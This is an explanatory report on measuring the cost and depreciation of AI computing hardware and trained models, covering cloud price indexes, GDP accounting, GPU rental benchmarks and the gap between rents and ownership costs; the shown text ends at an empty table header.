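To include price changes in the cost of computing equipment, statisticians need to know how fast its price is falling for a given quality. Purchase prices alone don't show this, because new models are often faster at the same price.

A hedonic price index solves this by treating a product as a bundle of characteristics and estimating what buyers pay for each. Byrne, Corrado and Sichel (2021), in *The Rise of Cloud Computing*, applied the method to Amazon's cloud business. They collected 4,079 hourly prices for 55 types of rented virtual machine, using archived copies of Amazon's web pages from 2009 to 2016. For each pair of neighbouring quarters they estimated an equation of this form:

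log price = a + b₁ × log processor power + b₂ × log memory + … + δ × D

D is 0 for prices from the first quarter and 1 for prices from the second, so δ measures how much prices changed for machines with the same characteristics. The other terms covered storage, operating system and location. Linking the quarterly changes gives a price index.

The typical estimates were 0.21 for processor power and 0.63 for memory, although they varied a good deal from quarter to quarter. Using those estimates, a machine with twice the power and twice the memory is worth about 1.8 times as much. If Amazon replaced every machine with one that had double both, at the same hourly price, the index would fall by 44%.

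At the start of 2014, Amazon replaced most of its machine types with better ones at roughly comparable prices, and the index fell by 28% in one quarter. Byrne and colleagues built a similar index for database services. For storage, they simply followed posted prices, because a terabyte of storage stays the same product over time.

| Amazon service | Average yearly price change, whole period | To end of 2013 | 2014 to 2016 |
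|---|---|---|---|
| Computing, from 2009 | −6.9% | −5.1% | −10.5% |
| Databases, from 2010 | −11.6% | −3.3% | −22.6% |
| Storage, from 2009 | −17.3% | −12.1% | −25.1% |

Amazon's cloud prices fell much faster after Microsoft began posting its own in early 2014, and Byrne and colleagues suspect that Amazon was partly responding to the competition. If so, an index of rental prices reflects the seller's margin as well as the cost of the hardware. The study's data covered only list prices for machines rented without a commitment. Many customers moved to discounted long-term deals as they gained experience, so their costs probably fell faster than list prices for a while. The researchers didn't know how much of each service Amazon sold, so a rarely used machine type counted as much as a popular one.

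A faster fall in the quality-adjusted price affects growth accounting in two ways. Statisticians divide spending by the price index to estimate real investment, so if spending is flat and the index falls by 20%, real investment rises by 25%. The faster fall also raises the user cost of equipment that firms already own, which gives computers more weight in capital services. An index that misses quality improvements therefore understates both the growth of computing equipment and its weight, so growth accounting attributes too much of the resulting economic growth to productivity.

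### What old machines are worth and what they can do

The OECD manual describes an ageing machine with two profiles. The age-price profile shows what the machine sells for at each age, compared with a new one, and the age-efficiency profile shows how much work it can do at each age. The two profiles can be very different.

Take a server that works perfectly for four years and then fails, and assume that the rent for a working server stays constant. At a 10% required return, the remaining rents determine what it is worth:

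| Age | Work it can do, compared with new | Price, compared with new |
|---|---|---|
| New | 100% | 100% |
| 1 year | 100% | 78% |
| 2 years | 100% | 55% |
| 3 years | 100% | 29% |
| 4 years | 0% | 0% |

If a company has equal numbers of new, one-year-old, two-year-old and three-year-old servers, its fleet is worth 65% of its replacement price but can do as much work as a new fleet. An estimate of its computing capacity based on the value of its equipment would be about a third too low. Statisticians therefore keep two measures of capital, one based on prices to measure an economy's wealth and one based on efficiency to measure how much its equipment can produce.

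Machines bought at the same time go out of service at different times. The OECD manual reports that once statisticians account for this, the group as a whole often loses value at a roughly constant rate. It recommends assuming a constant rate, partly because this simplifies the arithmetic. Efficiency and price then decline at the same rate, so one number can describe both.

### How economists measured the depreciation of earlier computers

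The best source for the constant depreciation rate is the resale-price method of Charles Hulten and Frank Wykoff. Their 1981 studies covered many kinds of equipment and buildings, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles US GDP, adopted their figures. But the studies did not include computers, according to Doms and colleagues. Stephen Oliner filled part of the gap in the early 1990s with estimates for mainframes and peripheral equipment. He added a machine's age to a hedonic equation to separate the effect of age on its price from the effect of its slower speed.

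Doms, Oliner and colleagues used the same approach for personal computers. They gathered nearly 13,000 prices for 1985 to 2002 from dealers' guides to used PCs. A PC lost about half of its remaining value with each year of use, so it was nearly worthless after five or six years. The BEA built their estimates into its December 2003 revision of the national accounts. The version designed for the accounts was the 34% ageing rate described earlier, which leaves out the falling price of new PCs because the BEA records that separately.

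Geske and colleagues used 3,112 prices for Compaq and Gateway computers, from the same family of guides. A computer's price fell to a third of its original level within two years, or about 42% a year. That is slower than the 50% in the other study, possibly because of scrapped machines. Owners threw out or gave away the least valuable computers, which therefore have no sale prices, so an average of sale prices makes depreciation look slower than it was. Geske and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, while Doms and colleagues adjusted for scrapped machines.

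Resale prices can also make depreciation look too fast. Geske and colleagues separate out the value a computer loses the moment someone buys it. This loss comes from installation costs and from second-hand buyers being unable to choose the configuration. It happens only once, so treating the first year's fall in price as the rate for every year would overstate total depreciation. Both problems are likely to affect estimates for AI chips, which a later section covers.

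### Servers that GDP may leave out

Statisticians can only depreciate equipment they know about. Byrne and colleagues found that large cloud companies' capital spending grew by 21% a year from 2010 to 2015, while official figures for investment in IT equipment grew slowly. One possible explanation is that cloud companies used their machines more intensively than their customers would have, so the customers needed fewer of their own. Another is that cloud companies were building their own servers, which the official figures missed.

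Statisticians record a company's purchase of a finished server as an investment, but they may record its purchases of circuit boards and processors as ordinary supplies, which don't count towards GDP because they are assumed to be used up in making something else. If the company assembles the parts into a server and keeps it, the server is an investment that never appears as a sale.

There is only indirect evidence that official statistics miss IT equipment that companies build for their own use. In 2015, US industries that provide IT services used $58.6 billion of electronic goods as supplies, yet official tables showed them producing no electronic equipment for sale. Byrne and colleagues assumed that the finished equipment was worth only what its parts cost, which is conservative, since a PC sells for about four times the cost of its electronic parts. On that assumption, investment in 2015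 exceeded the official figure by $58 billion, or 0.32% of GDP. One of their footnotes gives $117 billion, but $58 billion matches both the value of the parts and the percentage. The correction would add about two percentage points to the yearly growth of investment in IT equipment from 2007 to 2015, but only 0.03 points to GDP growth.

### AI hardware in US GDP, 2025 and 2026

GDP includes a server's full purchase price, or acquisition cost, in the quarter when a company buys it, while productivity statistics spread the server's contribution over its working life, valued at user cost. A boom in chip purchases therefore raises measured investment immediately and capital services over several years.

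Carpinelli and colleagues report that US purchases of computers and related equipment grew at annualised rates of 104%, 62% and 46% in the first three quarters of 2025. Private fixed investment grew by 7.1%, 4.4% and 1.0% in those quarters, and IT equipment and software contributed 7.6, 4.5 and 1.3 percentage points to that growth. Without that contribution, private fixed investment would have shrunk slightly in all three quarters.

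The effect on GDP was much smaller because companies import much of the hardware. GDP covers only what a country produces, so statisticians subtract imports. If a cloud company buys a wholly imported server for $40,000, investment rises by $40,000, imports rise by the same amount, and GDP doesn't change. Building the data centre and designing chips in the United States do count as domestic production.

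The server adds to GDP once it starts earning money. If the cloud company rents it to a foreign customer, the rent counts as an export. If an American AI company rents it to run a chatbot, the rent is a business expense, and GDP instead includes what consumers pay for the chatbot. Carpinelli and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that sales of services from the new data centres could soon add about as much to GDP as the investment had. They assumed that the data centres would stay busy and that prices would hold up.

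The same accounting applies to 2026. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* reports that the four largest US cloud providers planned about $325 billion of capital spending for 2025, and that forecasts for 2026 exceeded $500 billion. The larger the imported share of that spending, the less reliable headline investment figures are as a measure of growth in US production.

### Trained models as capital

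A trained model is also an asset, since its developer pays for it once and sells access to it for months. The BEA already counts software and research as investment, but neither category was designed for trained models. Some economists have proposed supplementary accounts that would treat the computing used in training as an investment in the model. These accounts would need a depreciation rate, which *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (January 2026, revised December 2026) estimates.

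The study uses weekly sales of 358 model versions between February 2024 and October 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace that resells access to models from most developers. A version's abilities are fixed when it is released and its weights don't wear out, so any loss of value is obsolescence. The median version that was among the most capable at release lost half its share of revenue within twelve weeks of its launch period. The study's central estimate is a loss of 96% a year. Newer models from rival companies took about four fifths of the lost share.

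| Asset | Yearly loss from ageing | Source of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Leading model version | 96% | share of marketplace revenue |
| Packaged software | 55% | BEA, three-year life |
| Personal computer | 34% | resale prices, adjusted for the national accounts |
| Software a company writes for itself | 33% | BEA, five-year life |
| Server | about 28% | six-year life in company accounts, converted by the BEA's method |
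| Research by AI developers' industries | 16% to 22% | BEA |

The 96% measures a version's share of a market that was growing very quickly. Revenue on OpenRouter rose about twelvefold over a typical leading version's first year, so the median version that was still on sale a year later earned only about 8% less than at the start. According to the study, share is the right measure for national accounts because they record changes that affect every asset of a kind separately from ageing. An owner who wants to know what a model will earn next year needs the change in dollar revenue. If the market grew only as fast as the total revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, the median version's revenue would fall by 67% to 78% in its first year, still far faster than any estimate for computers.

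OpenRouter's customers are also unusually willing to switch. The data leave out large companies with negotiated contracts, which probably change models more slowly. How quickly a model loses share also depends on what people use it for. A leading version's share of programming work halved in about nine weeks, while its share of role-play took seven months to halve and its share of translation didn't decline.

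Developers keep selling model versions long after most of their value is gone. The median version stays available for 16 months, but it has only 2.5% of its peak share when its developer announces its retirement, at around 11 months. Statisticians usually infer depreciation from how long an asset stays in service, which here would give a loss of about 71% a year. A model's age-price profile drops steeply even though its age-efficiency profile is flat.

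Some of the money spent on a model pays for data, methods and infrastructure that its developer will reuse. The study estimates that these assets together lose 39% to 50% of their value a year, based on how quickly rivals catch up after a developer takes the lead.

The depreciation rate determines how much of the spending on AI models adds to a country's wealth. Net investment is spending on new assets minus the loss of value of existing ones. If spending grows steadily at a continuous rate g and assets depreciate at a continuous rate δ, net investment is g/(g + δ) of total spending. The study uses values of g from 0.5 to 1.0, or spending growth of about 65% to 170% a year. With δ at 3.2, a 96% yearly loss, only 14% to 24% of spending on model versions is net investment. At the BEA's 33% rate for software that companies write for themselves, the share would be 56% to 71%. If half of developers'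 spending went into the longer-lived asset, the overall share for 2025 would be about two fifths, but no developer publishes that split.

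## What do published GPU rental prices measure?

Owners have to calculate user cost, but anyone can look up a rental rate, so outsiders often estimate the cost of a training run by multiplying its chip-hours by a published rate. In the first half of 2026, published H100 prices ranged from below $1 to about $7.40 per hour, so 10 million chip-hours would cost anywhere from less than $10 million to about $74 million, depending on the rate chosen.

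### What an hour's rent includes

The rent pays for the chip, its share of the server and network, electricity, cooling, the building, staff, customer support and the provider's profit.

What a GPU rental price includes varies by provider. Amazon and Microsoft price a whole server with eight H100s, including its CPUs and memory. Pulse, which tracks the prices of the largest clouds, divides those prices by eight. Google prices the parts separately, so Pulse adds the price of each chip's share of the CPUs and memory to that of the chip. Oracle quotes a price per chip.

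A single H100 on an online marketplace may come without a fast link to other servers. A small job doesn't need one, but a training run on thousands of chips does. AI developers that rent on that scale often take machines without the provider's software and choose the storage, networking and processors themselves, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026). The chip-hour they buy is a different product from an hour on a single marketplace H100, even though the chip is the same.

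### On-demand, spot, reserved and negotiated prices

In 2026 the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates futures markets, asked for comments on how computing prices behave. According to the law firm Willkie's briefing *Great Question, Let's Break It Down* (2026), the request distinguishes between on-demand, spot, reserved and committed purchases.

An **on-demand** customer starts and stops renting at will and pays the posted price. According to SemiAnalysis, providers rarely change this price. They cut it if too many chips sit idle, and raise it if the chips are full and customers seem willing to pay more. One provider's on-demand price is therefore flat for months and then jumps. Between price changes, shifts in demand affect how many chips are in use.

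**Spot** capacity is a cloud company's leftover capacity, which it can usually take back at short notice. That normally makes it cheap, but not in a shortage. In early 2026, customers were competing to pay $14 an hour per chip for Amazon's spot servers with Nvidia's B200, the successor to the H100. Traders also call any price for immediate delivery a "spot" price, and several GPU indexes use the word this way for ordinary on-demand rentals.

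**Reserved** and **committed** customers promise to pay for a fixed period in return for guaranteed machines or a lower price. Some of these prices are public discounts from a price list, but most large contracts are private and do not appear in any public database. SemiAnalysis finds that contracts of six months or longer make up most of the market. Smaller AI companies typically sign for one to three years. The leading AI developers dominate the four- and five-year deals, which can each cover 24,000 to 48,000 of Nvidia's recent GB300 chips.

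A contract price per hour is lower than an on-demand price partly because the contract customer also pays for idle hours. In October 2025, the midpoint of SemiAnalysis' price range for an H100 was $2.60 an hour on demand and $1.70 an hour on a one-year contract. A customer who used the chip for about 65% of the year would have paid the same either way, and one who used it less would have paid more under the contract. Contracts also usually require about 25% of the total price in advance. If the customer could have earned 10% a year on that money, paying early adds 1–2% to the true price.

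### How companies build the indexes

Silicon Data (2025) launched its H100 index in May 2025 as the first daily benchmark for GPU rents, using 3.5 million prices from rental platforms and adjusting for differences in configuration. It publishes separate figures for hyperscalers and neoclouds (specialists such as CoreWeave). CME Group's *The new currency for the AI economy* describes the neocloud index as a measure of hourly on-demand rates.

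Ornn, a trading platform for computing, bases its GPU price index on completed rentals. Brief Glance's *Ornn AI Brings GPU Pricing to Bloomberg, Taming the Compute Market* reports that the index reflects prices agreed between data centres and their customers, adjusted for differences such as hardware. *Intercontinental Exchange and Ornn Launching Suite Of GPU Compute Futures Contracts* (Chowdhry, 2026) reports that the companies involved call it the first computing index to rely only on recorded transactions.

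SemiAnalysis publishes two kinds of index. For its one-year contract price, it surveys more than 100 providers, buyers and sellers each month and reports the range from the 25th to the 75th percentile. It checks the answers against transactions, some of which it arranges itself, so it has both inside information and a commercial interest in the market. Its other index is an hourly composite, which SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes as a weighted average across hyperscalers, neoclouds, marketplaces and brokers. Each provider supplies at most one price an hour, hyperscalers get more weight, and the H100 index also blends in results from the contract survey.

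CF Benchmarks' draft *CF H100 Neo-Cloud GPU Compute Index* (2026) has the most detailed public rules for a GPU rental index. The index would take on-demand prices from 15 named providers every hour, exclude hyperscalers and accept marketplace listings only from machines that the marketplace has verified. It would cover only the SXM version of the H100, which manufacturers mount in eight-chip servers, because Nvidia also sells a slower plug-in card under the same name. Every listing would count equally, except that no provider could make up more than 25% of the total.

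| Index | Prices it uses | Type of rental |
|---|---|---|
| Silicon Data, neocloud H100 | rental platforms' prices, adjusted for configuration | hourly, on demand |
| Ornn | completed rentals | short-term |
| SemiAnalysis, one-year | monthly survey of over 100 market participants | one-year contract |
| SemiAnalysis, composite | market prices blended with the survey, hyperscalers weighted more | mixture |
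| CF Benchmarks, draft | listings from 15 named providers | hourly, on demand |

Rules such as the 25% cap affect the result considerably. Suppose a marketplace has 60 H100 listings at $1.90 and ten small clouds have four listings each at $3.00. The simple average of the 100 listings is $2.34. Capping the marketplace's weight at 25% raises the average to $2.73, and using one equally weighted price from each of the 11 sellers raises it to $2.90. All three averages are valid, but the first describes the typical listing and the last describes the typical seller. Neither measures what customers paid, because a listing doesn't record whether anyone rented the machine.

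The rules that protect an index against errors can also hide real changes. Under the CF Benchmarks draft, a provider whose average price moves by more than 33% between two readings is excluded until its price is within 30% of the middle of the other providers' prices. This removes typing mistakes, but it also excludes, at least for a while, a provider that really has raised its price by 40%. On-demand prices tend to move this way, staying unchanged for months and then jumping. SemiAnalysis also rejects implausible jumps in its composite.

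CME Group and Intercontinental Exchange have planned futures contracts based on the Silicon Data and Ornn indexes. Campbell reports in *Wall Street's GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC* that CME had hoped to launch in October but missed that date while waiting for regulatory approval.

### Why prices for one chip differ eightfold

The anonymous reference guide *SDH100RT SDB200RT Silicon Index*, from mid-2026, puts Silicon Data's H100 price at about $2.60 an hour for neoclouds and $7.40 for hyperscalers. The cheapest offers on open marketplaces earlier in the year were below $1. The hyperscaler price is nearly eight times an offer of 95 cents.

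The hyperscaler price is 2.8 times the neocloud price. It is a list price that seldom changes, and it includes a large company's support, security and range of other services. Large customers pay less, so the list price is closer to a ceiling than to a typical price. The neocloud price is about 2.7 times the 95-cent offer, which probably came with few guarantees about the machine or how long the customer could keep it.

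Even among neoclouds, published prices depend on whether the tracker uses advertised prices or completed rentals. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compares two measures from mid-October. An index of completed rentals, which gives larger deals more weight, stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median of 36 advertised prices from 34 providers was $3.53, or 29% higher. The gap is only a rough estimate because the two measures cover slightly different periods and sellers. Advertised prices should be higher if customers look for the cheapest offers and bargain over the rest.

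Neither measure covers what an AI developer pays for a very large cluster. Prices for tens of thousands of chips over five years are in private contracts, and SemiAnalysis estimates them from the announced size and value of the deals. A published index is therefore a better guide to the cost of a small or medium-sized job than to the cost of training a leading model, though people most often use it for the latter.

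### Two indexes in May 2026

In late May 2026, Silicon Data's H100 index reached $2.64 after a slow rise. Ornn's index had risen quickly to about $3.20 and then dropped to $2.63. Some news reports described a sharp fall in GPU rents, but only Ornn's index had fallen sharply.

The *Silicon Index* guide, the source of this account, strongly favours Silicon Data. According to the guide, the more volatile index probably covers a narrower part of the market, so a few unusual prices can move it. This is plausible because an average of completed rentals depends on which rentals take place. If 90 customers rent a chip for $2.50 and ten urgent customers pay $4.00, the average is $2.65. If 60 customers pay $2.50 the next day and 40 urgent customers pay $4.00, the average is $3.10, though no provider has changed a price.

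The guide also treats Silicon Data's steadiness as a sign of accuracy, which is less convincing. On-demand prices are steady because providers seldom change them. SemiAnalysis finds that posted prices often move only after contract prices do, and by March 2026 it was almost impossible to find an H100 to rent for any length of time. A posted price of $2.60 means little if the provider has no chips to rent at that price. If a customer paid $3.20 for one of the few available chips, that rental would appear in an index of completed rentals but not in a list of posted prices.

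*AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) reports that Ornn's index rose again, from $2.69 to $3.28, in the month to 7 September. The index of completed rentals that EconoTimes followed was at about $2.62 in mid-September, judging by its later change. Either the two indices were measuring different rentals or rents fell by a fifth in nine days. For estimating the rental cost of a three-month training run, an average over the whole period is safer than any single day's reading.

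### The H100's price, 2023 to 2026

The H100's price history is very different for hourly rentals and one-year contracts, so the table lists them in separate columns. The contract figures, and the hourly figures from 2024 to April 2026, are ranges from SemiAnalysis.

| Date | Hourly rental | One-year contract |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | | $2.70–3.40 |
| Peak, 2023 to 2024 | about $8 (Research Affiliates) | $2.50–3.30 |
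| April to June 2024 | $3.90 | $2.20–2.50 |
| October to December 2024 | $2.85–3.15 | $1.90–2.10 |
| April to June 2025 | $2.50–3.00 | $1.80–2.10 |
| October 2025 | $2.20–3.00 | $1.45–1.95 |
| January 2026 | $2.20–3.00 | $1.50–2.05 |
| March 2026 | none available | $2.00–2.70 |
| April 2026 | none available | $2.10–2.70 |
| Late May 2026 | $2.64 (Silicon Data), $2.63 (Ornn) | |
| 7 September 2026 | $3.28 (Ornn) | |
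| 16 October 2026 | $2.74 (completed rentals, EconoTimes) | |

The $8 figure comes from the investment firm Research Affiliates, which dates the peak to 2024. SemiAnalysis' composite, which leans towards the hyperscalers, averaged $6.62 in the second half of 2023 and $5.78 in early 2024, so the peak may have come a little earlier. An $8 price probably came from a large cloud's price list or from a customer who needed GPUs urgently. Companies that signed one-year contracts at that time paid around $3.

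The midpoint of the price range for one-year H100 contracts fell 44% between early 2023 and October 2025, to $1.70. Contract prices then rose 38%, to $2.35 in March 2026. Comparing the $8 peak for hourly rentals with the $1.70 contract price gives a 79% fall, but about four fifths of that drop in dollars is the difference between hourly and one-year contract prices at the peak. SemiAnalysis' composite did not reflect the recovery in contract prices, moving from $2.84 in October 2025 to $2.80 in March 2026.

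EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reports that hourly H100 rental prices rose in the week to 28 November. Four years after its release, the chip cost about as much to rent as it had in the second half of 2024.

The B200's rental price rose more. Silicon Data's index for it was about $5.30 in mid-2026, and Ornn's was $6.75 in early September. Using Silicon Data's figures, TMTPost's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%* reports that hourly rents were 28% higher in November than in May, while 12-month contracts had risen by 22% and 24-month contracts by 14%. A 28% rise from about $5.30 would give roughly $6.80. EconoTimes gives an "implied" B200 price of $9.52 for 28 November, which usually means that someone calculated it from other data. That is about 40% above $6.80, which is a reason to prefer a series that uses one method throughout, even when a newer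 number is available.

### How an H100 came to cost less than $1

In April 2026, Research Affiliates' *When Will AI Be Both Powerful and Profitable?* described the H100's hourly rent as falling from near $8 in 2024 to below $3 by late 2025 and below $1 in early 2026. SemiAnalysis had just reported that rents on one-year contracts were up almost 40% and that chips were nearly impossible to find.

An endnote explains that the figure below $1 is an open-market price, while the earlier figures came from hyperscaler and index prices, which were still between $2 and $3 as of December 2025. The last step of the decline therefore came from a change of market. If the analysis had continued with the index, it would have shown flat or rising rents.

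The choice of rental price also affects the conclusion. Research Affiliates assumes that a chip earns rent for 60% of the year, so it brings in about $5,300 a year at $1 an hour and about $12,400 at $2.35. The first amount might not justify keeping the chip, while the second could pay for a good deal of its price. The marketplace rate of $1.87 in June 2026 suggests that prices below $1 were unusual by then, even on open marketplaces.

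### Comparing an H100 with its successors

A B200 costs about twice as much per hour as an H100, but it also does more work in that hour, so a fair comparison divides the rent by some measure of performance. The next table shows Ornn's prices of 7 September divided by peak speed and by memory speed, using Nvidia's published specifications. Peak speed is for calculations with 16-bit numbers, a common format in training. Memory speed is the rate at which the chip can read its own memory. The H200 is an H100 with larger and faster memory.

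| Chip | Rent per hour | Peak speed (trillion operations a second) | Rent per 1,000 trillion | Memory speed (terabytes a second) | Rent per terabyte a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | $3.28 | 989 | $3.32 | 3.35 | $0.98 |
| H200 | $4.56 | 989 | $4.61 | 4.8 | $0.95 |
| B200 | $6.75 | 2,250 | $3.00 | 8.0 | $0.84 |

An H200 rents for 39% more than an H100 but has the same peak speed, so it is more expensive per unit of peak speed, though slightly cheaper per unit of memory speed. Customers who rent it presumably have jobs that depend on memory, such as running a large trained model to answer requests. The B200 is the cheapest on both measures, at 10% to 14% less than the H100. It can also calculate with 4-bit numbers, which the H100 cannot, so its advantage is larger for models that work well in that format.

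A standard compute unit is meant to make such comparisons automatic. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes several. In May 2026, CME Group and Silicon Data defined one unit as an H100 calculating with 16-bit numbers for an hour, and gave other chips fixed conversion rates. The Chinese company DataCanvas bills customers in units equal to an hour of the older A100 at its top speed of 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second. An H100-hour is about 3.2 of those units. Li and colleagues found at least five different meanings of "standard compute unit" in use.

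A unit based on 16-bit speed would count an H200 as equal to an H100, although the H200 rents for 39% more. It would count a B200 as 2.3 H100s, although the B200 rents for 2.1 times as much as an H100. CME Group later designed futures contracts that avoid this problem by covering the H100 and the B200 separately. Each contract covers 730 chip-hours, or about a month of one chip.

Li and colleagues argue that any unit based on a manufacturer's specifications measures a chip's advertised performance rather than its actual performance. Chips slow down when they overheat, and they lose time exchanging data. In a test of a common data-sharing operation, eight linked H100s reached 87% to 93% of ideal scaling, depending on the amount of data. Li and colleagues propose rating chips by measured performance instead. The resulting conversion rates differ from those based on specifications by 10.5% for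 the H200, about 31% for the Chinese chips Ascend 910B and Muxi C500, and 74% for AMD's MI300X.

They are promoting their own unit, and they acknowledge that outsiders cannot reproduce the measured values from the manufacturers' specifications. Buyers can therefore choose a conversion rate that anyone can check or one that may be more accurate for a particular job. The checkable rate is usually good enough for comparing Nvidia chips, whose designs are similar. Between an H100 and an MI300X, the 74% disagreement over the conversion rate is larger than most price differences the unit is supposed to reveal.

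## Why can the rental rate differ from the owner's cost?

In a competitive market with no shortage, the rent for a chip should equal the full cost of owning it, which is the user cost plus running costs. If rents were higher, more companies would buy chips to rent out, and the extra supply would push rents down. If rents were lower, owners would stop replacing old chips, and supply would shrink until rents recovered.

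Researchers often rely on this equilibrium condition. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) values the computing of four AI companies at cloud rental rates, although such companies also buy many chips, because renting and owning should cost the same in a competitive market. According to a footnote, the market isn't competitive because Nvidia has such a large share. The condition can still hold despite Nvidia's dominance, because a high chip price raises both the owner's cost and the rent. It requires competition between the companies that rent chips out, and enough hardware and power for them to expand.

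As an example, the table uses Carpinelli and colleagues' costs for a 72-GPU rack. It combines them with an assumed 10% required return, a 30% yearly loss of value for the rack and a 5% yearly loss for everything around it. Electricity makes up $105,000 of the running costs.

| Yearly cost of one rack | Amount | Per GPU-hour, if 85% of hours are sold |
|---|---|---|
| Rack: 40% of $3 million | $1,200,000 | $2.24 |
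| Land, building, power and cooling: 15% of $1.5 million | $225,000 | $0.42 |
| Running costs | $190,000 | $0.35 |
| Total | $1,615,000 | $3.01 |

On these assumptions, a provider breaks even at about $3 per GPU-hour, including the return its financiers require. Actual rents can be well above or below that.

### Idle hours, selling costs and risk

The rent from the hours a provider sells must also cover the cost of the hours it doesn't. The rack's break-even rent is $2.56 if the provider sells every hour and $4.27 if it sells 60% of them. A provider that lets customers start and stop at will must keep spare chips, so it has to charge more per hour than one whose customers have signed for a year. Idle time alone would explain the gap between the H100's on-demand and one-year prices in October 2025 if customers rented the on-demand chips about 65% of the time.

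Providers also pay for sales staff, customer support and the software that lets many customers share a data centre, and the table leaves out these costs. An AI company that trains its own models on its own chips avoids most of them, so its cost per hour can be below the market rent even when no provider is making an unusually high profit.

Long contracts are cheaper per hour partly because chips lose value. A customer who signed for four years at a fixed price would pay about $10,500 a year for the $40,000 chip from the earlier example, a third less than its user cost in the first year. The fixed price is an average of the user cost over the four years, so it isn't a discount.

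A long contract also moves risk to the customer. If a much better chip arrives early, or a new algorithm does the same work with less computing, a provider renting by the month has to cut its price, while one with a four-year contract keeps collecting the old price. According to Transformer's *Will bets on price of compute help or harm AI economy*, specialist cloud companies cannot hedge this risk and have to act as "their own insurance company". They should therefore be willing to accept a lower expected return on a long contract than on a short one. In a shortage, customers may pay extra for a long contract because it guarantees them chips.

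Customers who pay in advance take on the risk that the provider fails. *A Defaultable-Commodity Framework for Compute Capacity Contracts* (2026) prices this risk using the chance that the provider survives, the refund if it doesn't and the expected cost of outages. Suppose a chip-hour from a perfectly reliable provider is worth $2.00. If another provider has a 5% chance of failing before delivery, and customers would then get back 40% of that value, its chip-hour is worth 0.95 × $2.00 + 0.05 × $0.80, or $1.94. Expected outages might lower that by another two cents. The discount grows with the risk of failure, so a very cheap contract may signal a risky provider.

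### Market power

A provider has market power if it can keep its price above full cost without losing most of its customers to rivals. Amazon, Microsoft and Google have about 65% of the global cloud market, according to figures that Carpinelli and colleagues cite. A company that keeps its data and software with one of them will not move everything to save a few dollars an hour. This helps the large clouds keep H100 list prices far above those of specialist providers. However, the biggest customers can negotiate, and specialist providers compete for them, so market power probably adds much less to the cost of training a leading model than one would expect from list prices.

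### Scarcity rent

Rents can also rise above full cost when every provider wants to expand but none can do so quickly, because power connections, chip packaging and memory all take time to expand. Until new supply arrives, rents rise enough that some customers give up, and owners collect the difference between the rent and their full cost, which is called the scarcity rent.

The share of chips sitting idle can distinguish scarcity from market power. A seller with market power keeps its price high and leaves some chips unrented, whereas in a shortage nearly every chip is in use. By that test, the rise in H100 contract prices between October 2025 and March 2026 was mostly due to scarcity, because by March customers could hardly find a chip to rent.

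*Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* estimates how much owners lose when their chips sit idle for lack of electricity. It multiplies the number of chips by the hours they are idle and by the $2.40 hourly rent, so the loss on 10,000 H100s idle for a year is about $210 million. The paper calls the value of starting earlier a "speed premium". Electricity for the rack in the table costs only about 17 cents per GPU-hour, so an owner could pay double for power that arrived a year sooner and still earn far more than by waiting.

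The scarcity rent goes to whoever controls the scarce input. If chips are scarce and Nvidia raises its prices, Nvidia collects the scarcity rent, the owner's cost rises, and the gap between the rental rate and the owner's cost closes. If powered buildings are scarce, companies that already have them collect the scarcity rent. A memory shortage would benefit owners of existing chips, because competitors would have to buy new chips at higher prices. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) considers one scenario in which memory prices return to normal from 2028 and another in which they stay high through 2030.

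A shortage also raises the resale price of working chips. A user cost calculated from current resale prices therefore rises along with the rent, while one calculated from the original purchase price does not.

### Rents below full cost

In a glut, rents can fall a long way before owners switch their chips off. Once a company has bought a rack, the purchase price is spent whether or not the rack runs, so renting it out is worthwhile as long as the rent covers the running costs of about $0.30 per GPU-hour. At a rent of $1.50, an owner who sold every hour would have about $756,000 a year left after running costs. That is about half of the $1,425,000 needed to cover the loss of value and the required return, but the owner would lose more by switching the rack off.

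A newcomer will buy a rack only if it expects to earn the full $2.56 or more, so it stays out while rents are below that. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* calls the lowest running cost among existing fleets the "incumbent floor", a price that established owners can profitably charge and newcomers cannot match. Low rents can therefore last for years, until the old chips wear out or demand catches up.

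The H100 has already been through a milder version of this. *A Defaultable-Commodity Framework for Compute Capacity Contracts* attributes much of the fall in its rent to oversupply rather than obsolescence. The rent's recovery in 2026 supports this view, since obsolescence doesn't reverse. MBI Deep Dives' *The Shape of Compute Curve*, written in mid-2026, suggests that older GPUs would be much cheaper to rent if AI coding tools such as Claude Code and Codex had not taken off that year.

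Once a better chip than the H100 is on sale, nobody needs to buy new H100s, and their rent depends on what the same work costs on the newer chip. Their rent can therefore fall below the cost of buying them new even when there is no glut. A glut is likely only if the newest chips also rent for less than their full cost.

### Does an AI data centre pay for itself in a year?

Carpinelli and colleagues compared the cost of the 72-GPU rack with the rents cloud companies quoted in October 2025. Amazon charged $762 an hour for the rack, CoreWeave $756 and Oracle $1,152. These rents work out to $10.50 to $16 per GPU-hour, which is 3.5 to 5.3 times the break-even rent in the table. They concluded that an AI data centre pays for itself in around one year, which would mean that the equilibrium condition was far from holding.

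The study's figures give an even shorter payback period. At CoreWeave's price, a fully rented rack earns back its $4.5 million cost in a little over eight months. The longer estimate allows for factors the study could not measure, including idle hours, failed GPUs, overheads and discounts on long contracts. Extra charges for storage and networking would shorten the payback period.

The discounts matter most because contracts of six months or longer make up most of the market. In October 2025 an H100 typically rented for $1.70 an hour on a one-year contract, and a B200, which is the same generation as the rack's GPUs, has rented for about 2.1 times as much as an H100. That suggests a contract price of roughly $3.60 per GPU-hour for the rack, or a third of CoreWeave's list price. The table shows how long it takes to recover the $4.5 million at different rents.

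| Rent per GPU-hour | All hours sold | 85% of hours sold | 85% sold, rent falls 30% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
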